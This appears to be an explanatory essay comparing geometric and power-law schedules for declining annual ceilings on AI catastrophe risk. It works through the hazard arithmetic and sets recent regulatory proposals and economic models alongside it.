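# Geometric and power-law schedules for declining AI risk ceilings with the same cumulative total

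## What a declining AI risk ceiling is, and where the idea comes from

A declining AI risk ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe that AI development may create in any one year. The limit falls from year to year so that the total risk stays within a fixed amount, no matter how many years pass. "Catastrophe" here means something permanent, such as human extinction or an irreversible AI takeover. Because it can happen only once, the total risk across years matters even if each year's risk is tolerable on its own.

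A geometric schedule lowers the risk ceiling by the same percentage every year, while a power-law schedule lowers it by a percentage that shrinks over time. The two can allow the same total risk but differ greatly in how much they allow in the first decade or the fifth. No regulator, AI company or published paper appears to have adopted either schedule for AI or compared the two, which is why much of the comparison has to be arithmetic.

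### Hazard, ceiling and total

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The ceiling is the most hazard the rule allows in a given year. The total, B, is the sum of all yearly ceilings.

Hazards are useful here because probabilities of catastrophe in different years can't simply be added. If each of two years carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 75 percent, not 100 percent. The second year's risk matters only if the first year passes safely, which happens half the time, so it adds 25 percentage points to the first year's 50.

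Hazards do add. Cut a period into many short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 − h·dt, where h is the hazard at that moment, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period. So

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

In the two-year case, a 50 percent chance each year corresponds to a yearly hazard of 0.693. The two years add up to 1.386, for which the formula gives 75 percent. If developers use every ceiling in full, H equals B and the probability is 1 − e^(−B); it is lower if they stay below the ceilings.

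The difference between cumulative hazard and probability hardly matters when the hazard is small. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of 11.3 percent. The difference matters much more once the sum approaches 1.

For example, the total could be 0.01 and the ceiling could start at 0.001 a year. These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has proposed them. The probability of catastrophe over the whole future would then be just under 1 percent. A ceiling that stayed at 0.001 would use up the total in ten years.

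### Ord's risk budget

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for a falling limit in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which he defines as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction and an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

Ord considers what would happen if humanity got existential risk down to 1 percent a century and held it there. Humanity could then expect to survive about 100 more centuries on average, which is only 5 percent of the time that humans have already survived. He concludes that humanity has to "set a strict risk budget over our entire future" and ration it across the generations. Each century's share of the risk has to keep getting smaller, but it never has to reach zero.

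His worked example cuts the risk by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on forever. This is a geometric schedule with a step of one century. The chance of surviving every century is about 90.46 percent, and the cumulative hazard is almost exactly 0.1, the same as ten centuries at the initial rate. The example shows that an endless series of risks can have a small sum. Any decline fast enough to keep the sum finite would support the argument equally well, so the example is not a reason to prefer this particular curve.

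Ord thinks it may be easier than it sounds to keep risk falling. Some work done now, such as research on existential risks or building institutions to manage them, lowers risk in many later centuries at once, so a constant effort could produce a falling risk. The supply of new man-made dangers may also run out. Both are reasons to expect a downward trend, but we can't infer much from them about its speed or shape, which is where geometric and power-law schedules differ.

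Ord's budget covers every kind of existential risk and is measured by the century. Applying it to AI alone, year by year, is a demanding adaptation. A cut of a tenth per century is about 0.1 percent a year, while a geometric ceiling that starts at 0.001 a year and stays within a total of 0.01 has to fall by about 10 percent a year.

### A cap of one percent a month

The closest thing to a numerical risk ceiling for AI companies is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The post offers several ways to do this within the United States, most of which restrict something an auditor can count. For example, companies might have to spend at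 least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers, or use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

According to the post, the best option in principle is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk a company's operations will create over a specific future period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, choosing safer designs, or improving its monitoring.

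The figure of 1 percent comes from a short calculation that the AI Futures Project offers as an example, not a forecast. In this example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation of this kind might reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the project calculates an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

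The post does not show the intermediate steps, but they can be reconstructed. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Splitting that equally among three companies gives 0.17 each, and spreading each share over 18 months gives 0.0095 a month, or just under 1 percent. (Dividing the 40 percent by three and by 18 without converting it to a hazard gives 0.74 percent.) The published figure therefore fits a duration of about 18 months.

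That is a little odd, because 1.5 years is how long the transition takes when nobody slows it down. The figure's footnote is about how to define an irreversible takeover and gives no duration. Elsewhere the post estimates that pacing within the United States alone could add at most a year or so. If the transition took 30 months instead of 18, the same 40 percent would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month.

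The 1 percent is also an average. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum higher because the early stages may be less dangerous than the later ones. That view is hard to reconcile with a ceiling that starts high and falls. Regulators could also adjust the limit in response to Chinese regulation, and relax it if China sped up, instead of following a timetable.

The post acknowledges that a cap of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. It cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, so the cap would allow each company an hourly risk about 14,000 times as high, for a far worse event.

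If the cap stayed in force, a single company at 1 percent a month would accumulate a hazard of 0.12 a year and 1.2 in ten years, a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. Three companies would reach 3.6 in the same decade, or 97 percent. The cumulative hazard would grow without limit. A lower flat cap would only slow this growth, so at a tenth of the rate, one company would reach the same 70 percent in a century.

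The proposal concerns a dangerous transition that ends, so its flat cap is not a mistake. A flat cap has a finite total if the exposure is finite, and the authors expect domestic pacing to last only a limited time anyway. But they also say that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Over decades, a flat cap at this level would permit near-certain disaster, so a limit meant to last that long has to decline.

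Any cap on risk, flat or declining, also depends on someone being able to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable verdicts, and worries that a hostile government could abuse such a subjective standard. It also notes that an existing outside risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative risk estimates. A declining ceiling makes this measurement harder, since assessors would have to distinguish between ever smaller risks.

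### The proposals of November 2026

By the autumn, the heads of two leading AI companies were calling for limits of their own. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and what Amodei calls pacing the frontier.

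The numbers in this plan are in days. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The fifth principle would let regulators block the training or release of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

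A rule of that kind could produce a falling, flat or rising hazard, depending on how far the safeguards required at each level offset the added danger. The principle as reported does not specify how much risk may remain. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. Ord's argument applies here because even a very small risk adds up without limit if it stays the same every year.

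OpenAI's proposals concern capability too. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on common limits that they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

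Eight days later, OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the post with the company's president, Greg Brockman. In a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. This ceiling on intelligence would therefore rise. If OpenAI expressed it as a perplexity limit, the number would go down over the years as the company allowed stronger models, because lower perplexity means better prediction.

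None of these plans, as published or reported, contains a numerical ceiling on risk, let alone one that falls on a schedule. The stricter alternatives do not either. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. The bill is a prohibition and sets no yearly allowance of risk to reduce.

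The criticism of Amodei's plan does apply to risk ceilings, however. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval. If they are right, their own organisation's monthly cap has the same problem, as does any declining version of it. The choice between two schedules matters only if assessors can estimate hazard well enough to tell whether a company has kept to either.

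### Three questions for the comparison

If they can, the first question is how much of the total each schedule allows early and how much it leaves for later. These amounts can be calculated exactly. It is harder to tell which division is better, because that depends on when the danger comes and when reductions are easy to make. Simulations that divide a fixed total over an endless sequence offer some indirect evidence.

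A schedule also determines the percentage by which the ceiling must fall each year. That percentage can be calculated, but whether people can sustain it for decades is an empirical question. Accident and failure records show how risks have declined in other technologies. For AI, there are models of risk reduction and some measurements over a much shorter period.

If the ceiling is not lowered as scheduled one year, that year uses more of the cumulative total than planned. Later ceilings must then fall faster, or the schedule will exceed the total. The evidence for this is nearly all calculation, because nobody has yet used such a ceiling for AI.

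## The two schedules and how to match their totals

### When an endless series of risks has a finite sum

A ceiling that falls every year can still allow an unlimited total unless it falls fast enough to keep the sum finite. In the study of lifetimes, the corresponding total is the cumulative hazard. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, explains that this total normally grows without limit, and that if it doesn't, some share of the population never experiences the event. Statisticians sometimes call this share the cure fraction. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the cure fraction is the chance that it never happens.

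Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the condition to civilisation as a whole. In their economic model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is above zero if and only if the hazard summed over all time is finite. (They leave natural catastrophes aside and cite an estimate that these have a hazard below one in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, natural risk alone would use up a total of 0.01 in 8,700 years, so "forever" here means only that the man-made catastrophe never comes.)

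The same model can produce either kind of decline. A planner divides growing output between consumption and safety, and spends more on safety as people get richer and value extra consumption less. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and survival is possible. In a borderline case, the hazard approaches zero in proportion to 1/t, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. If the value drops even more slowly, the hazard levels off above zero.

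Those results assume that technology grows exponentially. If it grows only as a power of time, the hazard also follows a power law, and its sum is finite only if the decay exponent is above 1. With the parameters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the sum to be finite. So whether the model implies a geometric or a power-law decline depends on growth and on preferences.

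Freezing technology may not satisfy a declining ceiling. If the danger comes from having a technology, stopping development leaves the hazard constant, and the cumulative total grows without limit. If it comes from developing new technology, stopping could bring the hazard to zero. For AI, the first kind of risk comes from running existing systems and the second from training the next ones, and a ceiling would have to cover both.

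### The geometric schedule

Let a be the first year's ceiling and r the fraction of each ceiling that remains the following year. The ceilings are a, ar, ar² and so on, so the ceiling in year t is a·r^(t−1). Call their sum B. If we multiply every ceiling by r, we get the same series without its first term, which means that rB = B − a. Solving for B gives

B = a/(1 − r).

This works for any r between 0 and 1. A first ceiling of 0.001 and an r of 0.9 give a total of 0.01.

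For a fixed total B, the first ceiling is B(1 − r), so a slower decline requires a lower first ceiling. A regulator who wanted to reduce the ceiling by only 1 percent a year and keep the cumulative total within 0.01 forever would have to start at 0.0001.

The halving time n is the same at any point in the schedule. It satisfies r^n = 1/2, so n = ln 2/(−ln r), which is 6.6 years for r = 0.9.

After n years, the remaining ceilings form another geometric series, which starts at a·r^n and sums to r^n·B. The next ceiling is always the fraction 1 − r of that sum. With r = 0.9, developers may use a tenth of the remaining total each year. We could define the whole schedule by this rule, and a regulator would only need to know how much of the total was left to set the next ceiling.

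In continuous time, the hazard limit starts at a rate h and falls as h·e^(−kt). Its total is h/k, so a starting rate h and a total B require k = h/B. With h = 0.001 and B = 0.01, k is 0.1. A rate that falls continuously at 10 percent a year ends the year 9.5 percent lower, because each moment's reduction applies to a rate that has already fallen. The rate halves in 6.9 years, compared with 6.6 years if it drops by 10 percent once a year. The running example uses the continuous version because it is easier to compare with a power law.

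### The power-law schedule

The simplest power-law schedule has a ceiling of a·t^(−p) in year t. With p = 2, the ceilings are a, a/4, a/9, a/16 and so on. The annual percentage drop shrinks over time, from 75 percent in year 2 to 17 percent in year 11.

Whether the sum is finite depends on p. We can compare it with the area under the curve t^(−p) from 1 to some later date T, which is

(1 − T^(1−p))/(p − 1)

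for any p other than 1. If p is above 1, the term T^(1−p) shrinks towards zero and the area settles at 1/(p − 1). If p is below 1, the term grows and so does the area. The sum of the yearly ceilings behaves in the same way.

At p = 1 exactly, the area is ln T, which grows without limit. We can also prove without calculus that the total has no limit. The ceilings for years 3 and 4 add up to more than a/2, half the first year's ceiling, because each is at least a/4. So do those for years 5 to 8, each at least a/8, and those for years 9 to 16. Every doubling of the period adds at least another a/2, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

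But the sum grows slowly. It is about 2.9 times the first year's ceiling after 10 years, 5.2 times after 100 and 7.5 times after 1,000. If the first year's ceiling were 0.001, the total for a schedule with p = 1 would not exceed 0.01 until year 12,367. The schedule fails the condition for long-run survival, but any institution that might enforce it would be gone by then. A regulator could use the schedule with an end date, after which the permitted hazard would be zero or decline faster.

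### Years at risk

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks how anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, could have some chance of lasting forever. Its yearly chance of survival has to keep rising towards 1. He calls a sequence of yearly chances "survivable" if its infinite product is above zero, and he constructs both survivable and non-survivable sequences.

In his first construction, the chance of surviving year t is p^(b^(t−1)), where p is the chance of surviving the first year and b is a number below 1. The hazard is the negative logarithm of the survival chance, so in year t it is (−ln p)·b^(t−1), which is a geometric schedule. In his second construction, the chance of surviving year t is exp(−c·t^(−1−ε)), so the hazard follows a power law with exponent 1 + ε.

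To compare them, Eubanks defines "years at risk" as the number of years at the first year's hazard that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. It equals the total divided by the first year's hazard. For a geometric sequence, it is 1/(1 − b), or 2.5 years when b is 0.6. For a power law with exponent 2, it is π²/6, or about 1.64 years. For a power law with exponent 1 + ε, it is at least 1/ε, so an exponent only slightly above 1 produces a finite but very large total.

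The running example is strict by this measure. Its total is ten times its starting rate, so it allows ten years at risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard today is about the same as that starting rate, 0.001 or 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of surviving forever from now on is about 65 percent. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, or about 430 years at risk. Their hazard rises for about 25 more years before it falls, whereas the ceiling starts to fall immediately.

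Eubanks also describes a practical way to get a geometric decline. Someone stores data on one hard drive, adds a drive every year and replaces any that fail. If each drive independently has a chance q of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all n drives in year n is q^n. When q is one half, the data have a 28.9 percent chance of surviving forever, the same as the chance of surviving 1.79 years at a constant yearly risk of one half.

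The corresponding plan for AI would be to add one independent safeguard a year. The weak point is the assumption of independence, as Eubanks acknowledges for his drives. If a single event could defeat every safeguard at once, and its yearly probability never fell, the chance of surviving forever would be zero. When hazards disappear at different speeds, their combined risk tends to fall more like a power law.

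### Adding a time scale

In the plain power law, the total and the first year's ceiling together determine the exponent, which can produce a schedule few regulators would want. If the total is ten times the first ceiling, p has to be about 1.106. The second year's ceiling is then 54 percent below the first, and 58 percent of the total is still unused after a century.

A time scale, τ, solves this. The hazard limit becomes h(1 + t/τ)^(−p), where t now counts from zero. While t is small compared with τ, the fall is fairly gentle, and much later the curve behaves like t^(−p). The total over all time is hτ/(p − 1), again only if p is above 1. Setting that equal to B gives

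τ = (p − 1)B/h.

For any exponent above 1, this value of τ gives a power-law schedule with the same starting rate and total as the exponential curve h·e^(−ht/B).

The exponential curve is the limit of these power laws as p grows. With a starting rate of h = 0.001 and a cumulative total of B = 0.01, the exponential curve falls to 36.8 percent of its starting rate after ten years. The power law falls to 25 percent with p = 2, 32.8 percent with p = 5 and 35.0 percent with p = 11. The difference between geometric and power-law schedules is therefore partly one of degree, and a power law with a high exponent is almost geometric for as long as anyone is likely to follow it.

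The time scale makes the hyperbolic schedule (p = 1) reach a given total much sooner. A limit of 0.001/(1 + t/10) would reach a total of 0.01 after 17 years, compared with more than 12,000 years for the plain 1/t schedule, because it stays near its starting rate for longer. To make a hyperbolic schedule with the same τ take a century to reach that total, a regulator would have to start at about 0.00042.

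### Which features to hold equal

Two schedules with the same total can start at different levels, and part of any difference between them may then come from the starting point rather than the shape. A fair comparison needs a second condition, for which there are at least three reasonable candidates.

The regulator could give both schedules the same starting rate, which makes sense if nobody can change the present level of risk at once. It could instead make the first yearly reduction the same, if the speed of safety improvements is what limits developers. Finally, it could match the date by which developers will have used half the total, which makes the schedules equally front-loaded by one simple measure.

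These conditions give quite different power laws. The table applies each condition to an exponent of 2 and a total of 0.01, and all its figures come from arithmetic.

| Schedule | τ | Starting rate per year | First yearly reduction | Half the total used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | none | 0.00100 | 9.5% | 6.9 years |
| Power-law, same starting rate | 10 years | 0.00100 | 16.7% | 10 years |
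| Power-law, same first reduction | 19 years | 0.00053 | 9.5% | 19 years |
| Power-law, same half-use date | 6.9 years | 0.00144 | 22.4% | 6.9 years |

With these numbers, no exponent lets a power-law schedule keep the total and meet two of the three conditions at once. If it starts at the same rate as the geometric schedule, it has to fall faster at first to leave enough of the total for its long tail, and if its first reduction is no larger than the geometric schedule's, it has to start lower.

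Which schedule seems gentler depends on whether their starting rates or their first reductions are matched. With equal starting rates, the power law is harder on developers in the early years. It requires no more improvement at the outset when the first reductions are matched instead, but only because it permits about half as much risk to begin with.

In the running example, both schedules start at 0.001 a year and total 0.01. The geometric one halves every 6.9 years, while the power-law one has p = 2 and τ = 10 years. Matching the starting rates seems the most natural choice for a ceiling on an existing industry, which has some level of risk on the day the rule takes effect. A regulator who could choose the starting level freely might reasonably prefer another choice. The first full year's ceilings are slightly below 0.001 (0.00095 for the geometric schedule and 0.00091 for the power-law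 one) because both rates fall during the year.

The two schedules also differ in how robust they are to error, even when their totals are equal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures reduce the hazard as (1 + t)^(−2) while technology raises it as (1 + t)^k. The combined hazard has a finite sum if k is below 1 and an infinite one if k is above 1, so somewhat faster growth in danger is enough to make catastrophe certain.

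The same idea applies to measurement errors. Suppose assessors underestimate the hazard by a factor that starts at 1 and grows as 1 + t/10, so that after ten years the true hazard is twice what they report. Developers who used the geometric ceilings in full would accumulate a true hazard of 0.02 over all time, twice the intended total. Under the power-law schedule, the true hazard would fall only as 1/(1 + t/10), and its sum would grow without limit.

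An exponential decline would keep the sum finite even if the error grew as the square or the cube of time. The practical difference between the schedules is smaller than this suggests, at least for a few generations. After a century, the power-law schedule would have accumulated 0.024 and the geometric one 0.020.

### What happens when a new regulator starts again

A regulator who takes over a geometric schedule needs to know only the current ceiling and the yearly percentage, not the start date, because the rest of the schedule has the same shape as the whole. Suppose a new agency arrives after ten years, finds 0.00368 of the total left and applies the original rule to it. It will set a starting rate of 0.000368, which is the rate the old schedule had reached.

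Under the power-law schedule with p = 2 and τ = 10, the limit after ten years is 0.00025 a year and the remaining total is 0.005. If a new agency keeps the formula but restarts time at zero, it will set a starting rate of 0.0005 a year, double the current limit. Developers may then use 0.0025 over the following decade instead of 0.00167. The agency stays within the total, but later generations get less because the schedule is front-loaded again.

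To continue the original curve, the agency has to use a time scale of 20 years instead of 10, since the time scale grows by one year for every year that passes. It can calculate this number from the original start date, or from the remaining total B and the current ceiling h, because τ = (p − 1)B/h still holds for those values. So a power law doesn't strictly need an agreed start date, but the agency needs two facts instead of the one needed for a geometric schedule, and it has to know that the time scale should change.

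If a new agency restarts the power law every ten years, the remaining total halves each decade. After 50 years only 0.00031 is left, against 0.00167 without restarts. If an agency restarted it every year, developers could use one eleventh of the remainder each year, which is a geometric schedule with a yearly reduction of 9.1 percent. In the limit of continuous restarts, where regulators always act as if the power law had just begun, the result is exactly the geometric schedule of the running example.

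Economists have studied a closely related problem since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). In Strotz's problem, a person with a fixed stock to consume over time makes the best plan according to present preferences, then reconsiders it later with whatever stock is left. If the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is, the later plan will confirm the earlier one only if the weights decline at a constant percentage rate. Otherwise the person keeps revising the plan, even though nothing unexpected has occurred.

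A risk total resembles Strotz's stock, and the restarted power law resembles the plan his consumer keeps revising. Strotz describes two remedies. People can bind themselves in advance, or they can choose only among plans they will actually follow. A law that listed the power-law ceiling for every calendar year would be the first kind of remedy. Adopting a geometric schedule because successors are likely to start again would be closer to the second.

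The comparison doesn't prove that a power-law schedule is irrational. Strotz distinguishes how far away a date is from where it falls in the calendar. Someone may value champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason doesn't change as the day approaches. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) proves more generally that plans can be consistent without a constant discount rate, and even with a hyperbolic one, provided that the rate for each future date doesn't depend on when the person decides. A power-law schedule tied to a fixed first year meets that requirement.

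Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of preferences that people tend to confuse. Preferences are stationary if only the gap between two dates matters, time-invariant if people judge each date by how far it is from the moment they decide, and time-consistent if later decisions agree with earlier ones. Any two of these properties imply the third. A power law isn't stationary, so a regulator who uses one has to give up either time invariance or time consistency.

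His experiment also suggests that a constant percentage doesn't guarantee that people will not change their minds. Students chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, and faced the same kind of choice again after four or five weeks. About half of those who changed their minds had stationary preferences. Choices about small sums of money are weak evidence about regulators, but a new agency could certainly abandon a geometric schedule for reasons unrelated to its shape. For instance, it could decide that it was entitled to a new total of 0.01, and neither schedule would prevent that.

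The agreed start date of a power-law schedule may be hardest to keep when the schedule spans generations. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group whose members discount the future at different constant rates can plan consistently if it treats time as having a fixed origin. They find this reasonable within a continuing group, but think it more plausible that successive groups, such as generations, will each judge the future from their own present. A risk ceiling meant to last for many decades would pass through several such successions, so a power-law version would need its first year, or the full list of ceilings, written into the rule.

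## What each schedule allows and demands year by year

### The running example in numbers

Both schedules in the running example start at a hazard of 0.001 a year and allow a total of 0.01 over all time. If developers use every ceiling in full, after t years they will have used a share 1 − e^(−t/10) of the total under the geometric schedule and t/(t + 10) under the power-law schedule. Each year's ceiling is 0.01 times the increase in that share during the year. The table gives the calculated ceilings in millionths, so 952 means a hazard of 0.000952.

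| Year | Geometric ceiling | Power-law ceiling | Total used, geometric | Total used, power-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 952 | 909 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 387 | 263 | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 142 | 115 | 86% | 67% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 28 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 8.3 | 99.995% | 91% |

The power-law ceiling is lower than the geometric one for the first 25 years and higher from year 26 on. In year 100 it is about 175 times as high. The gap in cumulative use is widest at the crossover, when developers have used 92 percent of the total under the geometric schedule and 71 percent under the power-law one. After 40 years, roughly one working life, they have used 98 percent under the geometric schedule and 80 percent under the power-law one.

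The geometric ceiling falls by 9.5 percent every year. For the power-law schedule, the ceiling in year t is

0.01 × [t/(t + 10) − (t − 1)/(t + 9)] = 0.1/[(t + 9)(t + 10)].

Under the power-law schedule, the ceiling is 0.1/[(t + 9)(t + 10)] in year t and 0.1/[(t + 10)(t + 11)] in the next year. Dividing the second by the first gives (t + 9)/(t + 11), so the yearly reduction is 2/(t + 11). The ceiling therefore falls by 16.7 percent after year 1, 9.5 percent after year 10, 6.5 percent after year 20 and 1.8 percent after year 100.

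The two schedules require almost exactly the same percentage cut after year 10. The power-law ceiling stays lower for another 15 years because it has already fallen further. It takes 4.1 years to halve at the start and 46 years after a century. Between year 1 and year 100, the geometric ceiling falls about 20,000-fold and the power-law ceiling 109-fold.

### A higher or lower exponent

The exponent p determines how much of the total a power-law schedule leaves for the distant future. Each schedule in the next table has the same starting rate and total as before, so its time scale τ is 10(p − 1) years.

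| Schedule | First yearly reduction | Reduction after year 100 | Used by year 10 | Used by year 50 | Used by year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5, τ = 5 | 22.3% | 1.4% | 42% | 70% | 78% |
| p = 2, τ = 10 | 16.7% | 1.8% | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| p = 3, τ = 20 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 56% | 92% | 97% |
| Geometric | 9.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

A low exponent makes the first years harder and the later ones easier. With p = 1.5, developers have to cut the ceiling by more than a fifth after the first year, but they don't use up 90 percent of the cumulative total until year 495. They reach that point in year 90 with p = 2, in year 43 with p = 3, and in year 23 under the geometric schedule.

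The crossover year depends much less on the exponent. The power-law rate overtakes the geometric one after about 29 years with p = 1.5, 25 with p = 2 and 23 with p = 3, and never before year 20, however high the exponent. A power law with the same starting rate is therefore the stricter schedule for the first two decades, and anyone who expects the rule to last only that long can ignore the long tail.

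### Which schedule allows more risk early

Power laws fall steeply at first, but whether they allow most of their risk early depends on which feature of the power-law and geometric schedules we match. This table compares the geometric schedule with power laws that have an exponent of 2 and the same total, using the three ways of matching from the previous section. The last row is the plain power law, which has no time scale.

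| Schedule | First year's ceiling | Used by year 1 | Used by year 5 | Used by year 10 | Used by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.00095 | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | 99.3% |
| Power-law, same starting rate | 0.00091 | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Power-law, same first reduction | 0.00050 | 5.0% | 21% | 34% | 72% |
| Power-law, same half-use date | 0.00126 | 12.6% | 42% | 59% | 88% |
| Plain power law | 0.00608 | 61% | 89% | 94% | 98.8% |

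If both schedules start at the same rate, the claim is false at every date, because the geometric schedule has always used more of its total by then. If their first yearly reductions match instead, the gap is wider, because the power law then starts at about half the geometric schedule's rate.

If both schedules use half their total by the same date, the power law has used a larger share of its total than the geometric schedule throughout the first 6.9 years, and a smaller share after that. Its lead is never more than 4.4 percentage points.

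The claim clearly holds for the plain power law, which would let developers use 61 percent of the total in the first year, at more than six times the geometric ceiling. If they used their full allowance every year, their cumulative use would stay above that under the geometric schedule until about year 43. A regulator who wrote "in proportion to 1/t²" into a rule without adding a time scale would get this schedule, probably without intending to.

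### Reasons to allow more risk early

The obvious reason is that people want the benefits of AI soon. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the losses from a delay, using an economic model of an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so they are judgments rather than measurements.

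In Gan's main case, the lab has to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops stronger models at the original pace. If the regulator knows only that safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the example implies, a policy that is safe enough in the worst case costs customers 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. If the regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as the example implies, the cheapest such policy would cost 4.1 percent over five years, but still about half over the first two.

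The losses from a strict ceiling therefore fall mostly in the first few years, which favours a generous early ceiling. But Gan doesn't weight services by the chance that anyone survives to use them. Because full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this omission makes the unrestricted path look better than it is.

A second argument is that the present generation should get a larger share of the risk because later, richer generations can better afford safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner at first gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard falls only after sacrifices begin. But the planner in their simulation discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, and one who gave later generations equal weight would start making sacrifices sooner.

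In the same model, faster technological progress can be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead in technology today would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 0.011, slightly more than the total in the running example, because civilisation would skip ten years in a dangerous state. This works only for danger that comes from having a technology, because developing the technology sooner may not change the total danger of developing it.

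People may also need capable AI systems to learn how to make them safe. The AI Futures Project lists this as an advantage of letting companies advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, since capable AI could help with safety research and with improving institutions. If so, accepting some early risk might reduce later risk by at least as much.

Gan's model offers a rough test of whether it helps to pause later. A lab stops work on stronger models for 12 months, moves the freed computing power to safety research, and then continues as before. Pausing at the very beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later date works better. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive with the strongest models. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models. The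 best time to pause is then after about nine months, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the beginning. A gain of three percentage points when both conditions favour waiting is a weak reason for a high early ceiling.

### Reasons to leave some of the total for later

The main argument for a long tail is that later ceilings have to be attainable. By year 100, the geometric ceiling is about one in 21 million a year and the power-law ceiling one in 120,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year. The geometric ceiling falls below that figure after 68 years and the power-law ceiling after 285. If nobody can run useful AI systems within such a limit, or show that they are doing so, governments will have to shut the systems down or change the rule, and most would presumably change the rule.

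Because the total is fixed, a long tail that allows more risk after year 50 leaves less for the years before it. If safety improves quickly, developers won't need the later allowance, and the steeper cuts they faced in the first decade will have been unnecessary.

Research on how to divide safety effort over time is also relevant, although it doesn't address how much risk to permit. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should, other things being equal, work on existential risks early and prioritize those that might arrive early. This is because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these problems later, while only those working now can help if advanced AI comes soon.

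Cotton-Barratt compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggests, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. One more unit of work is then worth about 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the answer. The relative value of work on the early case is the product of three ratios:

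- how likely the early case is compared with the later one (median estimate 0.22);
- how much better researchers can target work on it today (1.5);
- how much more work the later case will receive in total (10).

The product is 3.3, so work on the early case is worth about three times as much as work on the later case. In a second model, work done today attracts more work later, so work on the later case is worth more, by about 1.5 times. The estimates came from a handful of researchers at one institute and varied widely, and Cotton-Barratt hesitates to take the results at face value.

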